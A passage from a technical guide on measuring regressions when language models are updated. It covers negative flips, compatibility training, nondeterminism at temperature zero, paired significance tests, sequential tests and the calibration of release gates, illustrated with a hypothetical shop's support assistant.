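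Updating a language model can also make many individual outputs worse while the average score barely changes. Echterhoff and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 for the HellaSwag benchmark in the same way. Accuracy rose only from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of all cases were negative flips, which Llama 1 got right and Llama 2 got wrong. When the models summarised conversations, 49% of the summaries scored lower after the update, although the average score rose slightly. The 49% includes any fall in score, however small, so a team that grades replies on a scale needs to decide how large a fall counts as a regression.

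Sheng and Lu studied five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families of open models, released between 2023 and 2025. They ran each version once on six benchmarks, at temperature zero. The next table gives the range across the five updates.

| Benchmark | Task | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Share of old successes broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | −0.6 to +14.2 | 25% to 29% |
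| GPQA | Difficult multiple-choice science questions | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29% to 47% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | +3.1 to +35.6 | 3% to 24% |
| MATH | Harder mathematics | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5% to 55% |
| HumanEval | Short programs | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10% to 25% |
| MBPP | Short programs | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10% to 14% |

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but all 30 had negative flips, which are questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one got wrong. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 failed 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly, or 29% of those questions and 12% of all 3,000. Accuracy still rose by 2.1 points, so Qwen3 must have correctly answered about 428 questions that Qwen2.5 had missed. In the most extreme case, an updated Mistral model failed 248 of the 449 MATH problems that the old version had solved, although accuracy rose by 1.8 points.

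A flip does not always mean that a model has lost an ability. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%, and the old versions scored only 28% to 33%. Many of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses, and a new version that also guesses will get about three quarters of those questions wrong. A single run per version cannot distinguish these cases from real losses, but statistics based on repeated runs, such as the reliable change index, can help. The models had only seven to nine billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest current systems.

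### What a score for correctness leaves out

A new version can also get worse in ways that pass-or-fail tests don't measure. The tool *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compares two models that write Python code. It has each model attempt every task ten times, runs the programs against unit tests, looks for faults in the text of the code, and measures the running time and memory use of correct programs.

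The researchers used it on three types of update. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new examples, merging combines the weights of several models, and a release replaces a model with its supplier's next one. The figures below are changes in the number of faulty programs per 100, so a positive number is a regression. HumanEval+ contains short algorithmic problems, and BigCodeBench contains practical tasks that use many software libraries.

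| Update | Benchmark | Incorrect programs | Syntax errors | Missing imports or declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, fine-tuned on Kotlin exercises | HumanEval+ | −2.0 | +12.9 | +1.9 |
| CodeLlama, merged with Llama 2 | HumanEval+ | +18.7 | +9.0 | −3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o | BigCodeBench | +12.2 | +2.6 | +51.6 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4o mini | BigCodeBench | −11.4 | +0.3 | −28.3 |

The first row shows why the type of fault matters. Training CodeLlama on Kotlin, a different programming language, made it produce more Python that would not run at all. Overall correctness still improved slightly, presumably because gains on other tasks outweighed the loss. GPT-4o's result seems less worrying than it first appears, because the model often left out the lines that load a library, which a developer could probably correct with a clearer prompt.

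Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-4o mini made the generated code significantly slower on 80% of the HumanEval+ tasks. The figures for correctness and code faults are net differences between averages, so they don't show how many individual tasks had a different result after the change.

### Predicting which answers will break

If the shop could tell which live requests were likely to be negative flips, it could send them to a person. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs that can be checked without knowing the correct answer. One is the new version's low confidence in its reply. Others measure how far the two versions differ, for example in the probability they assign to the same reply or in their internal representation of it.

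No signal worked best in every case. The new version's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and was generally enough for school mathematics. On code and harder mathematics, signals that compare the two versions added useful information more often, but the best one varied between updates. Combining several signals rarely helped. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that confidence works well when the answer is a single choice, whereas one confident mistake anywhere in a fluent program can make it fail.

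The results also look better when the tester already knows which questions the old version got right. On those MMLU-Pro questions, confidence ranked a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen non-flip 82% to 85% of the time. On all the questions, this fell to 59% to 63%, where 50% is chance. One likely reason is that confidence is also low on questions that both versions get wrong. The shop would face this harder problem with live requests, because it wouldn't know which ones the old version would get right.

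### Ways to reduce negative flips

Yan and colleagues' positive-congruent training is designed to lower both the error rate and the negative flip rate. Their main technique adds a penalty when the new model's output differs from the old model's. The penalty has weight α on every training image and an extra weight β on images the old model classified correctly. With α = 1 and β = 5, the penalty's weight is six times as large on images the old model got right as on those it got wrong.

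For two small classifiers of the same design, the technique reduced negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4% of all images, while the new model's error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. Copying the old model only where it was right reduced negative flips only to 5.3%. The researchers say the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour on all the images before it can reproduce the correct answers.

The loss of accuracy can be much larger when the new model offers a bigger improvement over the old one. In one test, the new model had a larger network and more training data. The technique reduced negative flips from 3.6% to 2.3% but raised the new model's error rate from 23.8% to 28.6%. The relation between flips and accuracy implies that the technique prevented about 1.2 negative flips per 100 images and gave up about 5.6 positive ones.

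Averaging the outputs of 16 models reduced flips further, to 1.7%, and improved accuracy. But running 16 models for every request is too expensive for most services.

Adding categories can cause negative flips. For example, after "warranty" is added, the shop's classifier may put messages there that it used to sort correctly under "refunds". *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) raises the scores of the new categories during training and removes this bonus afterwards. To overcome the bonus, the model has to learn to recognise the old categories more clearly. Too large a bonus makes the model poor at the new categories, so it also learns from a separate model trained on all the categories without the bonus. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this reduced negative flips from 9.2% to 6.1% with almost no change in overall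 error. A variant with slightly fewer flips had an error rate 1.2 points higher than ordinary training.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that fits a large language model to one task. When the underlying model changes, a team has to train a new adapter, which Echterhoff and colleagues then train further into a compatibility adapter. For each word or part of a word in the training text, the adapter learns to match the new model's output if its own current prediction is right, and the old model's output if it is wrong.

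In the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this method reduced negative flips on HellaSwag by about 40%, from 10.3% to 6.1% of all cases. The new model's accuracy also rose, from 72.9% to 79.5%, which would itself reduce negative flips. The relative rate, which corrects for this, fell by about a fifth, from 52% to 41%. The method helped little when the old model was much weaker. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of a set of school mathematics problems, and aligning its successor with it reduced negative flips by 2% and lowered the successor's accuracy from 30% to 27%.

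**Weight interpolation.** Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, mix the two models' weights after training:

mixed weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × new weights

A larger α keeps more of the old behaviour. The team can adjust α in response to complaints without retraining, and the mixed model takes no more compute to run than either original. In a test on requests to a voice assistant, ordinary retraining with more data raised accuracy from 81.8% to 83.4% and broke 3.3% of all cases. The mixed model was just as accurate and broke 1.4%.

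The method works only if the new model's training starts from the old model's weights, because mixing two separately trained models can produce a poor model even when both are good. The method also gave no benefit in one test that added a category to a news classifier, where the mixed model broke 3.6% of cases and ordinary retraining broke 3.5%.

The shop could keep both versions and send requests that seem likely to flip to the old one. This would repair negative flips but undo positive ones. If the shop sent a random 100 of its 1,000 cases to the old version, it would on average repair six negative flips and undo eight positive ones. The warning signal therefore has to pick out negative flips much better than positive ones.

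Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of requests in three settings, using signals that compare the two versions. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points in one setting, did not change in another and rose by 1.8 points in the third, HumanEval. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gain is about three more correct programs. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, so a team choosing in advance might do worse.

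A company that rents its model usually has no access to the weights or internal values, so it cannot use the first three methods or many of the warning signals. The shop could instead choose a version for each type of request, such as sending gift-card refunds to the old version if the new one often gets them wrong. This works only while the supplier still offers the old version and does not change it without changing its name.

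### Should a new version keep the old one's successes?

The main argument for compatibility is that people learn when they can trust a system. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she knows it is reliable for elderly patients. An update raises accuracy to 98% but introduces errors for those patients, and she continues to trust its predictions for them.

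The researchers tested the idea in an online game in which paid workers sorted objects with an AI assistant. In each round, a worker could accept the assistant's answer, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or solve the task alone and earn nothing. The assistant was right 80% of the time and made its errors on a recognisable kind of object, such as blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. Workers did better when the update introduced no new errors. When the updated assistant failed on different objects, they earned less than with no update, because they had to learn its weaknesses again. Their results settled after a while, so part of the harm was temporary. A doctor who sees few patients of the affected kind might take much longer to adjust.

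Echterhoff and colleagues go further and argue for consistency even when both versions are wrong. For instance, the shop's staff may know that the classifier wrongly sends gift-card refunds to the orders team, and look for them there. If a new version sends them to the warranty team instead, neither flip rate changes, but the staff's workaround fails. In *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) assume that a change from one wrong answer to another does no harm, which is reasonable when nobody relies on the error.

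Making a new model compatible with an old one can also lower its accuracy. The image experiments show that holding a model close to a weaker one can prevent more improvements than regressions. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) reports that forcing more compatibility lowers accuracy further, although fitting the training to individual users can reduce the loss. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) proves that a no-regression constraint need not slow the usual rate of learning from more data, so the loss is not inevitable in theory. In practice, Bansal and colleagues found that developers could often gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but that high compatibility could require a clear loss.

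Copying an old model can also preserve its faults. Echterhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their adapter might pass on the old model's biases, but they did not test this. Even the old model's correct answers may not be worth preserving if they were lucky guesses or followed a rule that has since changed.

Much of the disagreement is about how much worse it is to break a working case than to leave a faulty one unrepaired. Träuble and colleagues give a rule for updating stored answers, such as the labels in a photo collection. If a negative flip does ten times as much harm as a positive flip does good, the system should replace a label only when the new one is more than ten times as likely to be correct as the old one. By the same reasoning, the shop's update, with its 80 positive and 60 negative flips, is worthwhile only if breaking a case does less than 80/60, or about 1.33, times as much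 harm as fixing one does good. If breaking a case does twice as much harm, the update is harmful overall despite the higher average.

Negative flips do the most harm when people or software rely on particular answers. Someone who gives a voice assistant the same command every morning will notice if it stops working. Stability matters less when each request is new and nobody has seen the old version's answer. The shop could therefore require the new assistant to handle every cancellation and common refund request that the old one handled correctly, and accept some negative flips on open questions about products.

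Comparing versions can also help limit how many correct answers a model loses when it gains a new ability. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method for teaching a model to decline image questions it cannot answer. A model that declines too readily also refuses questions it used to answer correctly, so the method sets the threshold for declining by measuring how many of those correct answers the model would lose on a separate set of images.

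## Telling a real regression from noise

The shop's update fixed 80 of 1,000 test cases and broke 60, but some results would have changed if the shop had just rerun the old version. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026), a study of how to choose the best model for each question, tested 14 models twice on the same 294 questions. The temperature was zero, and the random seed and all other settings stayed the same, but 221 of the 4,116 results (5.4%) still changed, 115 from right to wrong and 106 from wrong to right.

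The amount of noise varied by model and task. Between identical runs, none of Gemini 3.7 Flash's results changed, while 32 of DeepSeek V4 Flash's did. About 12% of coding results changed, compared with one in 588 in mathematics. Gains and losses mostly cancelled out, but Kimi K3 lost 11 correct answers and gained only 4, so its score fell by 2.4 percentage points. A team that had edited its prompt between those runs might well have attributed the drop to the edit.

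### Where the noise comes from

Part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of cases. Another 1,000 customer messages, collected in the same way, would include different problems, and the other version might score higher on them. Random sampling of outputs adds more uncertainty at temperatures above zero.

Replies can vary even at a temperature of zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to rounding. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

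A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. A customer's reply can therefore depend on how busy the service is. The lab points out that a graphics processor (GPU) gives exactly the same result each time it repeats the same matrix multiplication, which counts against the common explanation that replies vary because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

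The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. The lab gave a Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

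When the lab made the order of additions independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. But the software ran slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a test with a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, another program for serving models. A shop that rents its model usually can't make this change itself.

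Hardware can also affect the results. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the problem is worst in reasoning models, where a small rounding difference early on can change the chain of thought. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a small Llama model with 25,282 benchmark questions. Repeating the run changed 1.3% of the results, and switching the serving software or hardware changed up to 2.8%.

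The oracle can be noisy too. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) submitted programs to an online judge with a time limit. About 7% of the runs exceeded the limit, and the judge's timing can vary even for identical code. A judging model has the same sources of randomness as any other language model. If it gave the wrong verdict 5% of the time, independently each time, 9.5% of its verdicts would differ between two identical sets of replies. The shop can measure this noise by having the judge grade the same stored replies twice. But regrading won't reveal a consistent bias, such as a preference for long apologies, and averaging won't remove it.

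### From the standard error to a paired test

The standard error describes how far a measured score typically lies from the true score by chance. For a pass rate p on N independent cases, it is √(p(1 − p)/N). The shop's old version passed 80% of 1,000 cases and the new version passed 82%, so their standard errors are 1.26 and 1.21 percentage points.

If the shop had tested the versions on separate sets of cases, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.26² + 1.21²), or 1.75 points. Dividing the 2-point gain by 1.75 gives a z-score of about 1.1. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen 5% of the time if the versions were equally good.

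But the shop ran both versions on the same cases, so a hard case counts against both. A paired test takes this into account. The statistician Quinn McNemar showed in 1947 that only the cases on which the two results differ matter for such a test. If the versions are equally good, each flip is like a coin toss, with an equal chance of being a gain or a loss. For P positive and N negative flips:

z = (P − N)/√(P + N) = (80 − 60)/√140 ≈ 1.7

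A difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 9% of the time by chance. Pairing makes the test more sensitive, but the gain is still not significant. The 60 negative flips are not evidence of an overall decline either, because more cases flipped from wrong to right.

A team that cares about only one direction can use a one-sided test, with a threshold of 1.64. The shop's z of 1.69 would then narrowly count as a gain. However, the formula for z is an approximation, and the exact chance of 80 or more heads in 140 tosses is 5.4%, slightly above the 5% limit. When the result depends on details like these, it makes sense to collect more data. The team should also choose the test before it sees the results.

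Kübler and colleagues used the exact one-sided test to detect losses in models compressed by quantization. One 8-bit variant of the small Llama model changed 9.0% of the results and lowered accuracy by 0.79 points. Because the test used 25,282 questions, the probability of such a loss by chance was about 0.00002. Another 8-bit variant changed 8.7% of the results, but its gains and losses balanced, so the number of changed results is a poor measure of whether a model has got worse overall.

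### The smallest change a test can detect

A non-significant result may only mean that the test was too small. For a paired test with N cases, of which a share f flip, the smallest detectable change is approximately:

2.8 × √(f/N)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided 5% test, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting the change. In the shop's comparison, 14% of cases flipped, so the smallest detectable change is 3.3 points. To detect a 2-point change with the same reliability, the shop would need about 2,700 cases.

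| Cases | 5% of results flip | 14% flip | 25% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.6 points | 6.0 points | 8.1 points |
| 1,000 | 2.0 points | 3.3 points | 4.4 points |
| 3,000 | 1.1 points | 1.9 points | 2.6 points |
| 10,000 | 0.6 points | 1.0 points | 1.4 points |

The approximation breaks down for small slices, where a team should use exact coin-toss probabilities. If five cases in a slice flip and all five are losses, the two-sided probability is 6%. A result can be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test only if at least six cases flip, and with exactly six, all must flip in the same direction.

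Cases that never flip make the test longer without making it more sensitive, so Kübler and colleagues suggest removing them. They ran the small Llama model ten times on 12,032 questions, at a temperature of 0.3, and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. Removing these would almost halve the test. The remaining questions included 86% of the flips caused by one kind of compression and 89% of those caused by another, but the other flips occurred on questions that had looked stable. For the shop, those could be routine refunds that had never failed. It might therefore use a reduced suite for quick daily checks and keep the full one for releases.

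### Clustered cases and repeated runs

These calculations treat every case as independent. Suppose that the shop's 1,000 cases come from 200 templates, with five cases each. An update that breaks one case from a template will probably break others from it too. The design effect measures how much this increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases per template, and ρ is the correlation, within a template, of the differences between the two versions. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 1,000 cases give only as much information as about 333 independent ones, and z falls from 1.7 to 1.0. A team can avoid estimating ρ by using a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 200 templates at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference each time. The spread of these differences estimates the standard error.

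Running the same case several times also produces clustered data. Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, running each problem five times with each of two prompts. Treating the 495 runs for one model and prompt as independent made the interval about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems. With proper intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate.

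If each of N problems gets R runs, the variance of the average score is:

(B + W/R)/N

B is the variance in success rates between problems, and W is the average variance between runs of the same problem. More runs per problem reduce only the part of the uncertainty that comes from W. In this study W was small, because about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that benefited most.

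New problems therefore make a single score more precise than repeats do, unless problems are expensive to write. Five runs per problem are worthwhile, by the study's cost formula, if a new problem costs about 88 times as much as one run. The researchers recommend starting with two or three runs per problem, which is enough to estimate B and W. Most of the models ran at a temperature of 0.3, so repeats could help more at higher temperatures.

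Repeats are also more valuable when a team compares two versions on the same cases. Pairing the results case by case largely cancels out the effect of each case's difficulty, but the run-to-run noise of both versions remains. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that this noise typically made up most of the remaining noise across many benchmarks and pairs of models. In the paper's example of the 164 HumanEval tasks and models with about 50% accuracy, a difference has to reach 11 points to be significant without pairing or repeats. Either method alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and both together lower it to between 2 and 4.

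The shop can estimate the benefit of repeats by running each version twice. The two versions differed on 14% of cases. If 5.4% of each version's results changed between the two runs, as in Lee's study, run-to-run noise would account for 5.4/14, or 39%, of the variance of the paired difference. Averaging three runs of each version would then reduce the standard error from 1.18 to 1.02 points, and a gain that stayed at 2 points would have a z of about 1.96.

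The extra runs have to cover every case and both versions. If engineers rerun only the new version's failures and accept a pass on the second attempt, a case that passes 80% of the time will be recorded as passing 96% of the time, which would hide the unreliability that the suite is meant to detect.

### Accuracy on the suite and beyond it

Whether a difference is significant also depends on what the team wants to know. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3). Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected score on one fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is its expected score on all the questions that could have been in the set.

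For benchmark accuracy, only run-to-run noise matters, because the questions are fixed. If the shop's versions each change 5.4% of their results when rerun, the standard error of the difference on its own suite is √(0.054/1,000), or 0.73 points. The 2-point gain then has a z of 2.7, which is significant, but its z for generalized accuracy is still 1.7. The shop can therefore conclude that the new version is better on these 1,000 cases, but not that it will be better for future customers. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, notes that real pairs of models can also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

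Generalized accuracy is usually the relevant measure for a release, as long as the suite resembles a fair sample of customers' requests. Benchmark accuracy is more relevant when the suite is a list of specific tasks the assistant must handle, since the results don't need to generalize beyond those tasks.

Keller and colleagues also recommend considering generalized linear mixed models for the analysis. In a simple version, the probability p that a language model answers question i correctly is given by:

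ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + dᵢ

The number a is the language model's ability, and dᵢ is how easy question i is. The analysis treats the dᵢ as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the data, which separates variation between questions from variation between runs.

The researchers applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, but with narrower intervals. They also showed differences that can't be seen in an average. For example, a group of language models scored about 83% on both a task with small tables and a task on logical fallacies. Results on the table task varied more from question to question, but were more consistent when a model answered the same question again. A tester could therefore learn more by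 adding questions to the table task and by running the fallacy task more times.

The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions. A bell curve may fit question difficulty badly if almost every question is either trivial or impossible, as in the programming study by Zhou and colleagues. According to NIST's summary, mixed models offer some ways to check their assumptions, and a team that uses these models should run those checks. For a single comparison of two versions, the paired test is simpler and often sufficient.

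### Correcting for many comparisons

A team that checks many metrics will eventually find a "significant" change by chance. If nothing has changed and the team tests 20 independent metrics at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰).

The Holm–Bonferroni method keeps this overall chance at or below 5%. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 20 metrics, the smallest has to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on. The team stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

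This correction makes a large difference in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026), a re-analysis of the benchmark GSM-Symbolic. The benchmark contains 50 variants of each of 100 school mathematics problems, with different names and numbers. Language models scored lower on the variants, and the benchmark's creators concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the original 25 language models, using mixed-effects models to account for all 5,000 variants coming from only 100 problems.

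The change in accuracy was significant for eight of the 20 models before the correction. Afterwards, it was significant only for Microsoft's phi-2, whose accuracy fell from 60% to 40%. The variants also contained larger numbers than the original problems. When the researchers allowed for this, the uncorrected effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

The other models may also have been affected. Accuracy fell for 19 of the 20 models, which would be very unlikely if each model's accuracy were independently as likely to rise as to fall. The results are not independent, because all the models answered the same 100 original problems, but the pattern still suggests a common cause, and the larger numbers may be part of it. The data are too limited to say with confidence which models got worse, and they are weak evidence for a general claim about reasoning.

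The shop faces a similar problem when it divides its suite into 20 slices. Suppose the gift-card slice has 12 losses and 2 gains. The chance of at least 12 losses in 14 coin tosses is 0.65%, which looks convincing on its own but is above the corrected threshold of 0.25%. If the shop had named gift-card refunds in advance as its main concern, it could have tested that slice at the 5% level. If it noticed the slice only afterwards, it can write new gift-card cases and test those.

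Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine the evidence from several benchmarks, which could also be used for slices. The pooled test adds up all the gains and losses, so it works best when an update does a little damage everywhere. The "max drop" test is better at finding damage concentrated in one benchmark. It calculates a z-score for the losses on each benchmark, takes the largest, and simulates coin tosses to see how often chance alone would produce one that large. Fisher's method combines the separate p-values and is a compromise between the other two. A team that raises an alarm whenever any of the three p-values falls below 5% could have a false-alarm rate of up to 15%, so it may want a stricter threshold for each.

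### Has a single case really changed?

Sometimes the shop wants to know whether one particular case, such as a cancellation that worked last week, has got worse. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) adapts the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. The index is the change in a question's pass rate divided by a standard error, and the change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

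Cacioli tested two updates, Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, using a small version of each model. Each model answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Llama's accuracy rose by 1.6 points, and it did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Qwen's accuracy rose by 2.8 points, and it did reliably better on 15.3% and reliably worse on 12.7%. Cacioli concludes that small average gains can hide large changes in both directions.

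Repeated runs are the right way to study individual cases, but with this index, too many changes count as reliable. It uses the same standard error for every question, although most of the questions were always right or always wrong and so had almost no noise. For Llama, the resulting threshold is a change of 0.167, so a difference of two answers out of ten counts as reliable. If both versions have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of ten runs will differ by at least two correct answers about half the time. Even at a 90% chance, this happens 24% of the time. To keep false alarms below 5% for a question with a 50% chance, the threshold would have to be five answers.

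Cacioli also compares the results with chance by randomly swapping the labels of the old and new versions. The reported 95% limits are 229 improvements for Llama and 299 for Qwen. These limits are consistent with randomly assigning a direction to each of the questions already classified as changed (426 for Llama and 560 for Qwen). That procedure can test whether improvements outnumber deteriorations, but not whether there are more changes in total than noise would produce, because every swap keeps the total the same. A better check would pool each question's 20 answers and randomly divide them between the versions.

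The Llama counts are also inconsistent. The paper reports 426 reliably changed questions in the full set of 2,000 but 591 (321 improvements and 270 deteriorations) in a subset of 952, which cannot contain more than the full set. It also reports that 56.4% of the subset, or about 537 questions, changed by at least 0.2. All of these should exceed the threshold of 0.167, so 426 is too low under the stated rule. This also affects the comparison with chance, because the full-set counts of 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations are both below the limit of 229.

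Testing each question once at temperature zero flagged 329 questions, and the index classified 83 of those as unchanged. So 25% of the flags were false, by the index's own standard. This doesn't support the claim that the test "falsely flagged 25% of unchanged items", because the index classified 1,572 questions as unchanged and the test flagged only about 5% of them.

Despite these errors, noise does not explain all the changes. The number of correct answers out of ten changed by at least four on about 300 questions for Llama and about 470 for Qwen. Even if all 2,000 questions had a constant 50% chance of success, which would produce the most noise, only about 230 would change that much by chance. The updates evidently changed the models' behaviour on many individual questions, but the published percentages are unreliable.

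The shop could run each version ten times on its cancellation case and compare the passes and failures with Fisher's exact test, which works for small samples. A fall from nine passes to five is not significant (p = 0.14), while a fall from ten to five is (p = 0.03). Testing all 1,000 cases this way would require a much stricter significance threshold and many more runs. It makes more sense to reserve this test for a few critical cases and group the others into slices.

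### Setting a release gate

A gate can block a good version or let a bad one through, and a stricter rule against one error makes the other more likely. Suppose a new version is 2 points worse and 14% of the shop's 1,000 results flip. A one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate will detect the loss only about half the time. Accepting a 20% false-alarm rate raises that to about 80%. This may be worthwhile if a false alarm takes an engineer an afternoon to investigate and a missed regression leads to hundreds of wrong refunds. The only way to reduce both errors is to add more cases or more runs.

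Fixed limits that don't account for the size of the test can miss real losses and raise false alarms. Kübler and colleagues tried two rules from earlier work, an alarm for an accuracy loss above 2 points and an alarm for flips in at least 5% of results. The first missed the 0.79-point loss in the small Llama model. The second would have raised an alarm for the 8-bit variant whose gains and losses balanced. But with enough cases, even a trivial loss becomes statistically significant. The researchers' test also detected a 0.3-point loss in a larger model, which a company might accept for a faster service.

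The shop should therefore decide how large a loss would matter. If a gate blocks only statistically significant losses, a team can pass almost any version by testing it on very few cases. In a non-inferiority test, the shop instead sets a margin, say 1 point, and releases the new version only if the data rule out a larger loss. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.3 to +4.3 points, so the new version passes even though the shop can't show that it is better.

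A narrower margin requires a larger test suite. If two versions are equally good and 14% of results differ between them, the shop needs about 11,000 cases for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 1 point, or about 2,700 with a margin of 2 points. Losses within the margin can add up over several releases, so the shop also needs a fixed minimum score.

Critical slices still need their own limits. Even when a single failure blocks a release, a result with no failures is limited evidence of reliability. If an assistant makes no wrong payments in 300 independent test runs, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, because a system with that rate has a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without an error.

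Running a large test suite on an agent is expensive, so a team may want to stop early when the answer is clear. But applying the usual test after each batch and stopping at the first significant result raises the chance of a false alarm. With five equally spaced checks at the 5% level, that chance is about 14%. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% equally among the checks, which gives a 1% threshold for each.

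A sequential test, of the kind the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets the shop check the result after every case. Suppose the shop wants to distinguish an update where half the flips are losses from one where 60% are. It runs the cases in random order, starting with a score of 1. Each loss multiplies the score by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each gain multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Cases that do not flip leave it unchanged. The shop blocks the update if the score reaches 16 and accepts it if the score falls to 0.21. These limits give a false-alarm rate of about 5% and an 80% chance of detecting the worse update.

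If 14% of cases flip, the worse version in this example loses 2.8 points of accuracy. A fixed-size test would need about 1,090 cases to detect that loss as reliably as the sequential test, which needs about 680 on average if the version is worse and 470 if the two are equally good, although an individual test can take longer. Early stopping tends to exaggerate the size of a loss, because the test is most likely to stop just after a run of bad luck. If the shop needs to know how much worse a blocked version is, it should measure the loss again on new cases.

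## How the tests themselves are checked

A release gate's calculated false-alarm and detection rates are right only if the assumptions behind them are. The test suite may also contain wrong answers, and a judging model may score a reply incorrectly. A team can look for such problems by running the tests on material for which it already knows the right result.

### Comparing a version with itself

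In an A/A test, both samples come from the same version, so every reported difference is a false alarm. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, Ren and Ahn (2026) ran one on the logs of SharpInsight, a Chinese-language agent for business analysis that their team operates. The logs covered 8,537 turns (each a request and its reply) from 1,136 users. Ren and Ahn split the users into random halves 4,000 times and compared the halves on seven measures, such as the share of failed turns and how often users repeated a request.

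A simple test that treated every turn as independent gave at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits. It flagged a difference whenever z reached 2 in either direction. If turns were independent, that would happen in about 5% of splits for one measure and about 28% for at least one of seven unrelated measures. But turns from the same user resemble each other, and a few heavy users can shift a rate, a problem known as clustered errors. For repeated requests, the test gave a false alarm in 76% of splits, roughly the rate expected if its standard error were six times too small.

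Ren and Ahn's gate instead allows for clustering by user. They set a separate threshold for each measure using half of the 4,000 splits, and the gate raised a false alarm on 4.5% of the other half. Both sets of splits contain the same users, so the thresholds may need recalibrating when the traffic changes. The result also applies only to comparisons between groups of users over the same period, as in a canary release. Comparing this week with last week would also pick up changes in what customers ask.

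The shop can run an A/A test on its offline suite by running the old assistant twice and passing both sets of results to the gate. A few such tests aren't enough to establish the false-alarm rate, which could still be as high as 14% after 20 tests without an alarm. If the shop stores ten runs of the same version, it can compare 45 pairs, although the pairs are not independent.

### Planting known faults

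A team also has to check that the gate reacts to real faults, because a gate that approved everything would never raise a false alarm. Ren and Ahn planted defects in the logs of one half of the users. They blanked out answers, made users repeat their previous request, inserted unwanted sentences and lengthened response times. They ran the test 300 times for each defect at each of several strengths.

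| Measure | Normal level | False alarms, per-turn test | False alarms, calibrated gate | Rise that the gate detects 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
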